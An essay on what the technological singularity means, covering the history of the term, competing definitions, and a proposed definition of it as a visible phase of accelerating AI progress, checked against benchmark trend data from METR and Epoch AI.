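# The Singularity as a Visible Phase of Accelerating AI Progress

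## Where the word comes from and what it has meant

The technological singularity, usually shortened to "the singularity", is a hypothetical point or period at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human life cannot carry on as before. Most accounts give the main role to artificial intelligence (AI), but they agree on little else. Some writers mean the moment when machines start to design better machines than people can. Others mean a curve on a graph that climbs without limit. Still others mean a phase that people live through, when AI progress is visibly speeding up, new systems appear in quick succession, and a godlike AI may exist. Some people claimed in 2026 that the singularity had begun, and whether they were right depends largely on which meaning they had in mind.

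### From an obituary to a forecast

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technological progress through a memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published the memoir, *John von Neumann*, a year later. Ulam (1958) devoted one sentence to a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

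Later retellings tend to omit two details. First, the words are Ulam's summary. He put von Neumann's previous remark in quotation marks, but not this one. Second, Ulam described only how history appeared to the two of them as they lived through it. He did not report that von Neumann believed a singularity was really there, that a machine would bring it about, or when it would happen.

In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea its standard form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those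 activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Present-day writers divide up what Good ran together:

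- Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.
- Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, which is close to what Good meant by ultraintelligence. "Godlike AGI" is a loose name for its extreme form.
- Recursive self-improvement is the loop itself: AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same.
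- An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that this loop drives.

Distinguishing these terms reveals some gaps in Good's argument. His inference relies on only one of the many activities in his definition, so a system that surpassed people at designing AI but at little else could start the loop without being an AGI. The loop would not necessarily lead to an explosion, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last and the gains might gradually stop.

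Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected Ulam's word "singularity" to the cause Good had described. He first did so in *Omni* magazine in 1983, writing that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the center of a black hole (reprinted in Danaylov, 2012, *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*). In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes to it: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

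Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it the world would only get a glut of technical riches. The word's meaning had therefore shifted from change that keeps speeding up to the arrival of a new kind of mind. Vinge called this arrival a singularity because the old models of the world stop working at that point. He wrote that science-fiction writers had noticed this first, when their attempts to extrapolate honestly ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

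He also described what people would see as the singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs. Radical ideas would spread faster. In the mid-1960s they had seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 they seemed to take more like eighteen months, though he conceded that this might just be his own imagination failing with age. The idea of a singularity would itself become commonplace. Despite these signs, the event could still come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who set it off while adjusting a few parameters.

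The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word popular and changed its meaning again, from Vinge's event to a period. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defined it as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth rates will stay finite, he wrote, but the changes "will appear to rupture the fabric of human history", at least to people who have not enhanced their own brains with technology. He thought technology was then just reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. But the bend in an exponential curve moves when the curve is drawn on a different scale, so where the knee falls depends on the observer.

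Kurzweil has described the singularity as both a period and an event. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he called it an "event", the merging of human brains with AI, and kept the date of around 2045 from his earlier book. He also stressed that the word is a metaphor for people's inability to understand such a radical shift at their present level of intelligence.

### Two ways of growing fast

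One of Kurzweil's own illustrations shows how he could promise near-vertical growth and still deny that anything becomes infinite. Lily pads cover less than 1 percent of a lake, say one part in 128, and double every week. After seven weeks, they cover the whole lake. An owner who saw almost nothing on the water before leaving on a long holiday would be shocked on returning. This is exponential growth, which means that the doubling time stays constant. Each doubling adds more than the one before, and only the last few are large enough to notice.

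If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (a week, then half a week, then a quarter of a week), seven doublings take just under two weeks. In theory, seven million doublings would also fit within two weeks, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. The number of pads would therefore pass any given number before the second week ends. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time shrinks so fast that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. That date is called a finite-time singularity, and it is the only singularity here in the mathematical sense.

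A shrinking doubling time does not by itself produce a mathematical singularity. If successive doublings take a week, half a week, a third of a week, a quarter and so on, growth keeps speeding up, but the total time has no upper limit, so the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, behaves this way. Someone can therefore claim that progress will keep accelerating forever without implying that any curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

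Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible. He also found that critics who dismiss the singularity as unphysical often wrongly assume it must involve an infinite quantity. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) argued that a growth model can be useful even if it has a finite-time singularity. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists take them to mark where the theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth model probably marks the point where something the model leaves out takes over.

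### Sorting the meanings

By the 2000s, "singularity" referred to several distinct ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up; the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can forecast the dates of new technologies fairly precisely |
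| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will differ in kind from the past | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart, so that future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds close a loop, since each gain in intelligence goes into making the next | The loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and creates superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

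The chain reaction grows only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If 100 improvements lead to 110 more, and those to 121, the process keeps growing. If they lead to 90, and those to 81, it dies out after adding 900 in all. Good's argument gives no reason to expect the first case over the second.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, conflicts with two of the strong claims. Under the strong event-horizon claim, no such forecast is possible, and under the strong explosion claim, progress by then would be far ahead of the old trend.

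Some people accept one school without accepting another. Muehlhauser (2012) defended the idea of an intelligence explosion without assuming that the trend in chips would continue, that technological trends are exponential, or even that AI progress will accelerate. The futurist John Smart, whom Yudkowsky lists under accelerating change, expects a singularity but, in the passage Danaylov reprints, disagrees that what follows must be incomprehensible to people. Philosophers have mostly taken up Good's version. In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, Chalmers writes that the intelligence explosion is "now often known as the 'singularity'".

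Yudkowsky is less reliable on the history. He credited Vinge with coining the word and named Vinge's event horizon as the original meaning, but Ulam's sentence is 25 years older than the *Omni* article and starts from acceleration. Yudkowsky's other complaint is stronger. He wrote that many proposed definitions are only definitions, with no premises or conclusions, and asked what would make such a moment interesting apart from the label. Anyone who defines the singularity by what people can see should answer that question, even if the answer is only that the definition settles when to apply the word.

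Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature where Yudkowsky had three schools:

| Meaning | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
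| Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human intelligence comes to exist |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which AI succeeds humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
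| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where speeding up turns into slowing down |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time |

Some of these imply others, and many writers, including Vinge, mix them. Sandberg noted further disagreements that apply across the list. Writers differ on whether the change would happen to one small group or to the whole economy, whether it would happen on the timescale of computers or of history, and whether the important thing is a single point or the whole process.

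After years of collecting arguments from both sides, Amnon Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity (a turning point beyond which people cannot see) and superintelligence. This description fits Vinge and Kurzweil well enough, but Ulam's remark, to which Eden traces the term, includes acceleration and a break in history without superintelligence. Some later writers also don't accept all three parts. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones on a cosmic scale.

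Eden's formula also leaves open how long the discontinuity lasts, which may be a few hours or decades. He listed "an event or a period?" among the basic questions on which accounts disagree. An earlier overview by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, allowed for both with the phrase "an event or phase".

### Mechanism, shape and appearance

To tell whether a singularity is under way, it is more useful to group the meanings by what one would have to check. Good's explosion is a mechanism, so one would check who or what designs the new AI systems. Infinite progress and the inflexion point are mathematical shapes, as is accelerating change when stated strictly, so one would choose a quantity, measure it and fit a curve. A third group concerns what people living through the period would see. It includes von Neumann's "appearance", Vinge's symptoms and Kurzweil's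 rupture as ordinary humans would experience it. Sandberg's list has no entry for this group. The closest is the prediction horizon, but that concerns what people cannot foresee rather than what they can observe.

The singularity is under way on a perceptual definition when observers can plainly see that AI progress is speeding up, and on a quantitative definition when a specified measure passes a specified value or follows a specified curve.

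They can give opposite answers about the same events. One of the simplest models in Sandberg, which formalises a sketch of Yudkowsky's, shows how. Suppose machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. People are poor at telling apart machines far below their own level, and much better at telling apart machines near it. Sandberg represents this by letting apparent intelligence grow exponentially while real intelligence grows linearly. Observers would then see almost no progress for years, followed by a startling leap as the machines approached human level. They would report that progress had taken off, even though real intelligence was still rising at the same rate.

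## The singularity as a visible phase: the definition and its conditions

If the singularity is a phase that people can see, what such observers notice becomes part of its definition. Written out in full, the perceptual definition has five parts:

1. The singularity is a state that lasts for some time, not an instant.
2. While it lasts, AI progress is accelerating.
3. The acceleration is undeniable, meaning that people who look at AI can plainly see it.
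4. Developers are releasing many new systems.
5. Godlike AGI may exist.

The first three parts of the definition are necessary and together sufficient. The fourth, many releases, is only a typical sign. Outsiders learn what AI can do mostly from releases, so an acceleration that everyone can see will usually come with many of them. But a company can hold a system back, or put a year of improvements into one product instead of six, without slowing progress, so requiring many releases would make the singularity depend on companies' release schedules.

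The fifth part adds no requirement because "may" expresses permission here, so a phase of visible acceleration without a godlike AGI is still a singularity. The clause excludes two other views, that the phase cannot start until such a system exists and that it ends once one does. According to the American National Standards Institute's *What Is the AI Singularity?*, many experts consider AGI a prerequisite, which is close to the first view.

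### Similar definitions in print

Several writers have defined the singularity as a period, as Kurzweil did in 2005, but few have made visibility part of the definition. The closest recent definition is in Erden's *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), which describes "a period of significantly accelerated technological advancements" in which major breakthroughs arrive within extremely short times and together fundamentally change the human condition on the scale of a single lifetime. Erden treats endless acceleration as an idealisation and leaves open whether progress later levels off, so this definition doesn't need a mathematical singularity either.

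The largest difference is that Erden's definition requires breakthroughs to transform people's lives. Suppose AI systems improve faster every year for five years, and everyone can see it, but homes, hospitals and factories stay much as they were. Those years are a singularity under the perceptual definition but not under Erden's. Erden's definition also covers technology in general, with AI as the likely driver, and does not mention observers. Breakthroughs with that effect on people's lives would be hard to miss, though, so the two definitions probably differ most at the start, before daily life has changed much.

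They also differ over speed. "Accelerated" can describe progress that is simply much faster than before, so twenty years of very fast progress at a constant pace would fit Erden's wording. It would not meet the second condition, which requires progress to keep speeding up.

Erden separates this definition from any theory of what would cause such a period. Erden argues that present machine-learning methods cannot drive one, partly because a neural network tends to lose what it has learned when it trains on something new, but the definition does not depend on this argument.

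An older formulation comes from Max More, a transhumanist philosopher (transhumanists want people to overcome biological limits such as ageing through technology). In an exchange with Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he distinguished three kinds of singularity and expected only the third, which he called "Singularity as Surge". In a surge, technological progress keeps accelerating and transforms the human condition quickly, but not in one jump, and the rate of change need not approach infinity. Some people may be further along than others. He thought superintelligence was central to the surge, but considered it fairly likely that very long lives would come first. His best guess for the surge was around the middle of this century.

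More believed that war or a cultural revolt against change could slow or stop the surge. Kurzweil accepted the idea of a surge but disagreed that it could be disrupted this way. In his view, two world wars had not slowed the underlying trends, and the Great Depression had barely slowed them. He added that growth in a surge may look infinite to an observer who cannot keep up with it, though he did not make this part of the definition.

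Two other definitions are useful for contrast. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood limits the duration of the change to "at most, perhaps a decade". *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) requires that an AGI surpass human intelligence, that copies of it exist, and that it become visible. Such visibility conditions are rare, and this one applies to the AGI, not to the speed of progress.

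| Definition | Period or event | Acceleration | Visibility | AI above human level | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Period | Required | Required | Optional | None |
| Erden | Period | Much faster progress required | Not mentioned | Not part of the definition | The human condition changes within a lifetime |
| More | Period | Required | Not mentioned | Central, but may come late | People become posthuman |
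| Wood | Period of about a decade at most | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required as the trigger | An unprecedented break in history with unforeseeable results |
| Lara and colleagues | Event | Not required | Required, of the AGI | Required | The AGI is replicated |

### What a state allows that a point does not

Other writers define the singularity as a moment. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) defines it as the time when people build a machine that can redesign itself and whose intelligence then grows exponentially. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) gives a weak definition, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong one that is stricter than Walsh's, in which the singularity is the moment when machine intelligence goes to infinity.

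People may never agree on what level of intelligence counts as a singularity. Choosing infinity is an ingenious way around this, because a curve on its way to infinity passes every level. The paper also presents it as an advantage that people who use the strong definition are unlikely to mistake something else for a singularity. But no measurement will ever be infinite, so the definition avoids false positives only because nobody could ever use it to report a singularity.

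A phase of visible acceleration is like rush hour. It can begin so gradually that nobody can name the day it started, it can be stronger in one year than in the next, and it can end. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus doubts that there will be "a single magic moment" for later generations to look back on. This is an objection to defining the singularity as a point, since a phase does not need such a moment.

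More also preferred a phase because he worried that people who expect a specific date will treat it as a day of salvation and stop taking responsibility for what happens before it.

If the singularity is a state, it can also end. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued that the singularity has already happened, as the industrial revolution, and was over by the close of 1918. He found all the features people expect of a singularity in the long nineteenth century, including unpredictable exponential growth in technology and a disorienting transformation of human life. DeLong (2017), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, took up the idea but dated the first stage from 1750 to 1870 and the second from 1870 to 2010. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, denies that any past transition was strictly a singularity, because societies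 eventually learned to govern each disruption through new norms and institutions. This counts against a point of no return, but it is consistent with a state that ends when societies learn to govern it. The industrial revolution does not meet the perceptual definition in any case, because AI did not yet exist.

A simple growth model shows how a phase of acceleration could end without anyone noticing at first. Suppose there is a limit *K* to what AI can achieve, and capability *X* follows the logistic equation, which Sandberg applies to knowledge:

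*dX/dt = rX(K − X)*

Here *r* is a constant. While *X* is small, growth is almost exponential. As *X* nears *K*, the last factor shrinks towards zero and so does growth. If capability doubles every year early on, the climb from a tenth of the limit to nine tenths takes a little over six years. The yearly gains increase until *X* reaches half of *K* and then decrease, so progress is fastest when it stops accelerating. The second condition would therefore cease to hold just as people were seeing faster progress than ever before, and they might take years to realise that the phase was over.

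Progress would then slow. If researchers later found a new method with a higher limit, a second phase could begin, so this definition allows more than one singularity.

### Five test cases

| Case | What happens | First verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Many releases | Developers launch a new system every week, but none can do more than last year's | Not a singularity |
| Hidden laboratory | Progress accelerates inside one laboratory, and nobody outside knows | Not while it stays hidden |
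| Steady exponential | Capability doubles every two years for forty years | Depends on what "accelerating" means |
| Plateau | One system far surpasses people, and nothing better follows | Not during the plateau |
| Divided experts | Progress is accelerating, but half the experts deny it | Not yet |

The case of many releases is the easiest to judge. Many releases are a typical sign of accelerating AI progress, but in this case progress isn't accelerating, so the case fails the second condition.

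The hidden laboratory meets the second condition and fails the third. The singularity could therefore begin on the day of a press conference, even though nothing in the laboratory changed that day. The definition also rules out the claim by the science-fiction writer Terry Bisson, in an editorial on the singularity, that it had already happened and "We missed it." If the singularity has to be undeniable, everyone can't have missed it. Lara and colleagues think a laboratory's secret would not last, because once four people know something, even the cat knows it. This proverb isn't evidence, but it becomes more plausible the more people a laboratory employs.

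Whether a steady exponential counts as accelerating is harder to decide, because each year adds more than the year before but the doubling time never changes. The technology writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that such a curve looks the same from every date on it. Wherever the graph stops, the last stretch seems to shoot upwards, so in Kelly's example, Benjamin Franklin could have concluded in 1800 that the singularity was happening then.

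In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) rejected one of the charts in Kelly's essay because it had a logarithmic time axis, on which nobody can validly extend a trend. He agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere but argued that its consequences differ. Only a few thousand scientists were interested when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000. The network's later growth from 10 million nodes to 80 million was also three doublings, but its effects were far more transformative.

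Kurzweil's reply fits a perceptual definition because it places the change in what people would notice, not in the shape of the curve. After forty years of doubling every two years, capability would be about a million times its starting level, and half of that would have come in the last two years. If growing yearly gains count as acceleration, the early decades would probably fail the third condition and the later ones would meet it. If acceleration requires shrinking doubling times, none of the forty years would qualify. The first, looser reading is open to a complaint in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a 2002 post to the SL4 mailing list, that what Kurzweil calls the singularity is only "the ordinary progress of technology".

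Kelly also argued that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it. He imagined a caveman telling his friends that they had started talking, and the friends wondering whether he was drunk. If Kelly is right, nobody will recognise the deepest changes until afterwards. But the third condition requires only that people see things speed up, and Kelly granted that they would.

The perceptual definition differs most from Vinge's and Wood's when progress plateaus. Both of their definitions depend on the arrival of such a system. Under the perceptual definition, if people watched progress speed up for a year or two beforehand, those years might count, but the system's continued existence would not prolong the phase. Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, expects growth to level off in a similar way. He argues that every natural process that seems exponential turns out to follow an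 S-curve, and that the growth still to come after Kurzweil's "knee" is only about ten times what has already occurred. This would rule out a runaway process, but a tenfold rise within a few years would still be very visible.

In the last case, if half the experts deny that progress is accelerating, then the acceleration is plainly deniable, even if they are wrong. But it matters whether they are denying the acceleration or the singularity. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) answered that his company's systems lacked two essential features, the ability to make themselves smarter and intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. It noted that a model's parameters stay fixed once it is in use, and that a smarter model requires another training run with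 new data selected by people. Someone could accept all of this and still see that AI progress was accelerating, so a survey that asked experts whether the singularity had begun would overstate how many of them deny the acceleration.

### Why define it by what people can see?

The main advantage of the perceptual definition is that people can apply it without knowing why AI is improving. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, and that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. It also quoted the claim "We are in the Singularity." That claim is premature if "Singularity" means Good's self-sustaining loop, but it could be true under the perceptual definition, and outsiders could check it without knowing how much of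 the research AI was doing. They could agree that the phase had begun while disagreeing about whether better algorithms, more chips or AI researchers were causing it.

The definition also matches one ordinary use of the word, though this supports it only weakly. The Alignment Forum's wiki, written largely for AI safety researchers, lists a range of meanings, starting with "a period of rapid change". AISafety.info, an introductory site, describes a future period of extremely fast progress that radically changes the world, but adds that people have used the term inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much. Even the claim in Axios fits imperfectly, because the reason given was that AI is "already superhuman at many things", which is about how capable AI is, not how fast it is improving.

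One objection is that the definition may describe observers rather than AI, because how dramatic progress looks depends on the observer's position. More wrote in 2001 that he expected "a powerful swell, rather than a sudden spike". Broderick (2001) replied in *That swell spike* that the difference was a matter of perspective. What people now experience as a swell is a dramatic spike on a graph that covers thousands of years.

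But many useful terms depend on how things appear. Apparent magnitude, for example, measures how bright a star looks from Earth. A faint star nearby can look brighter than a brilliant one far away, but the measure is still precise, and it is what someone needs to find the star in the sky. To avoid confusion, astronomers keep a separate measure, absolute magnitude, for how bright the star really is.

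The perceptual definition also requires that progress actually be accelerating, because people cannot see an acceleration that is not happening. In Sandberg's model, observers see a sudden leap while machine intelligence rises steadily. Sandberg suggests that the steeper curve might describe the machines' ability to affect the world as well as people's impression of them. If it does, the observers are right about AI's effects, even though raw intelligence is not accelerating. If the curve describes only their impression, they are wrong and the second condition fails.

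This answers only part of the objection. Two worlds could have identical AI systems, yet the singularity could be under way in only one of them because the public there knew more about the systems. Anyone who wants to know what the systems can do needs a different definition.

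## What it means for AI progress to accelerate

The perceptual definition requires AI progress to be accelerating, but people use that word for three different claims:

- Progress is fast.
- Progress became faster at some date.
- Progress keeps getting faster.

The definition requires AI progress that keeps getting faster. A car that has driven at 130 km/h all day is fast. A car that went from 65 to 130 km/h at noon and has stayed there became faster, but it stopped accelerating just after noon. Only a car whose speed is still rising is accelerating now. Continuing acceleration is the hardest of these three claims to support, and people often offer evidence of fast progress, or of one speed-up, as if it proved that progress is still accelerating.

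### The answer depends on the scale

AI capability has no agreed unit of measurement. One common measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI system is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks.

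Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. This is what happens over two years:

| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | Change in year one | Change in year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in hours | 1 | 8 | 64 | +7 | +56 |
| Number of doublings | 0 | 3 | 6 | +3 | +3 |
| Chance of failing in any one hour of work | 50% | 8% | 1% | −42 points | −7 points |

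The last row assumes that the system is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. All three rows describe the same systems, but progress accelerates when measured in hours, stays steady in doublings and slows in failures per hour. Hours might matter most to someone deciding which jobs to give to AI, and failures to someone who has to clean up after its mistakes.

Researchers usually plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale because exponential growth then becomes a straight line. Progress accelerates on that scale only if the doubling time shrinks. This is the stricter of the two meanings of acceleration discussed earlier for a steady exponential.

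Other measures have the same problem. The essay *General capability* argues that capability has no good vertical axis. In its example, one person gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four. The first score is 50 percent higher, but that doesn't mean the first person is 50 percent better at maths. For any capability that only ever rises, there is a scale on which its whole history is a straight line. Anyone who claims that AI progress keeps getting faster therefore has to specify the scale.

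A sudden speed-up at a particular date is less sensitive to this choice. Let *X* be capability on one scale and *f(X)* the same capability on another, where *f* is smooth and increasing. The rate of progress on the new scale is

*f′(X) · dX/dt*

*X* is almost the same just before and just after the date, so *f′(X)* is too. If *dX/dt* suddenly doubles, the rate on the new scale also doubles. Changing the scale can turn a steady trend into a gradually accelerating one, but it cannot create or remove a sudden change of pace.

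### One speed-up in Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, which it estimates as a roughly 90 percent increase in pace. The earlier figure is less reliable because Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 for this comparison and advises caution with scores from before 2023. If the true earlier pace was 10 points a year, the increase was only 50 percent. Progress in those years was also uneven, with the best score rising by just 0.3 points in the 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude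 3 Opus.

A later analysis by Epoch AI starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since then the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. The scores in Epoch's table show almost no further acceleration within that period. The best score rose at 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

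OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its internal version of the index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This is only 2.4 points above Epoch's figure, and the two versions may not combine the same tests, so it is weak evidence of a second speed-up.

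Epoch AI's method for detecting accelerations assumed a single change of pace, which is one reason to doubt that the index sped up only once. Epoch acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore compared eight curves, from a straight line to hyperbolic growth. The researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, used it to predict the scores of models from the following six months, and measured the error. They then added the next model and repeated the process.

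They did this for four measures of capability. For three (the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted most accurately. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep. Several other curves that bend upwards also predicted well, so the data available in April could not rule out that progress was still gradually speeding up. The near-identical rates before and after GPT-5 are evidence against gradual acceleration, at least for the index.

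The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, did not accelerate. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. Epoch also noted that the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can train models on such tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

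An index of this kind also has a scale built into it. For its mathematics score, Epoch assumed that a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

*P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

where *a* represents how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. One more unit of ability raises this to 73 percent, and another to 88 percent. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.7, so a straight line on this scale is already exponential growth in the odds. The formula is a reasonable choice, but it is still a choice, and another formula could space the same models differently.

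A dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Mythos shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Todd, a writer on AI trends, said the model was on trend on Epoch's index but represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's version. A reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data, and that one merely converted the scores to Epoch's scale. If the reader is right, the conversion alone determined whether progress appeared to have sped up.

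### METR's shrinking doubling times

METR's figures seem to support continuing acceleration even when progress is measured in doublings. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks. Time horizons doubled about every 196 days for models since 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024.

But these periods overlap, so a single speed-up could produce all three figures. Suppose the time horizon doubled every 12 months from 2019 to 2023, and every 3 months in 2024 and 2025. That makes five doublings in the first five years and eight in the last two. The average doubling time is then 6.5 months over all seven years, 4 months over the last three and 3 months over the last two. METR's three figures, converted to months, are 6.4, 4.3 and 2.9. METR fitted lines to its data instead of averaging like this, and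 the real history was less tidy, but the example shows that one speed-up is enough to produce shrinking figures. Showing that progress keeps getting faster would require doubling times that shrink across periods that don't overlap.

A total's growth rate can also rise when the growth rates of its parts do not. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies (not counting Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the overall growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as its share of the total increased. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 9 that triples every year, and another starts with revenue of 1 that grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold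 in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. The same could happen to an average of AI abilities if some improve faster than others.

By early 2026, METR's tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three doublings, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling, which is far too wide to tell whether the doubling time had changed in the previous few months.

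METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (about 110 days), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, METR had found a shorter doubling time of 89 days. The difference does not prove a slowdown, because the tasks had changed, but it provides no sign that the doubling time was still shrinking.

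The same update found much weaker results on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't measure how fast the models are improving, but they make it risky to assume that the trend on software tasks applies to everything else.

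OpenAI's records of its own research work suggest something similar. Its coding agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. This is rapid improvement, but a system with a time horizon of a working week should complete well over half of such tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam pointed out that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict. He concluded that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. OpenAI cautions that employees may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved. If the new tasks were harder, the success rates would understate the progress.

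### What happens when people count releases

Most people don't follow capability indices, but they notice new products. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam cited release dates compiled by Forbes as the clearest sign of acceleration. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next flagship model and 73 to the one after that. In 2026, the gaps averaged about 60 days. The gaps between OpenAI's GPT models fell from over 400 days to under 100.

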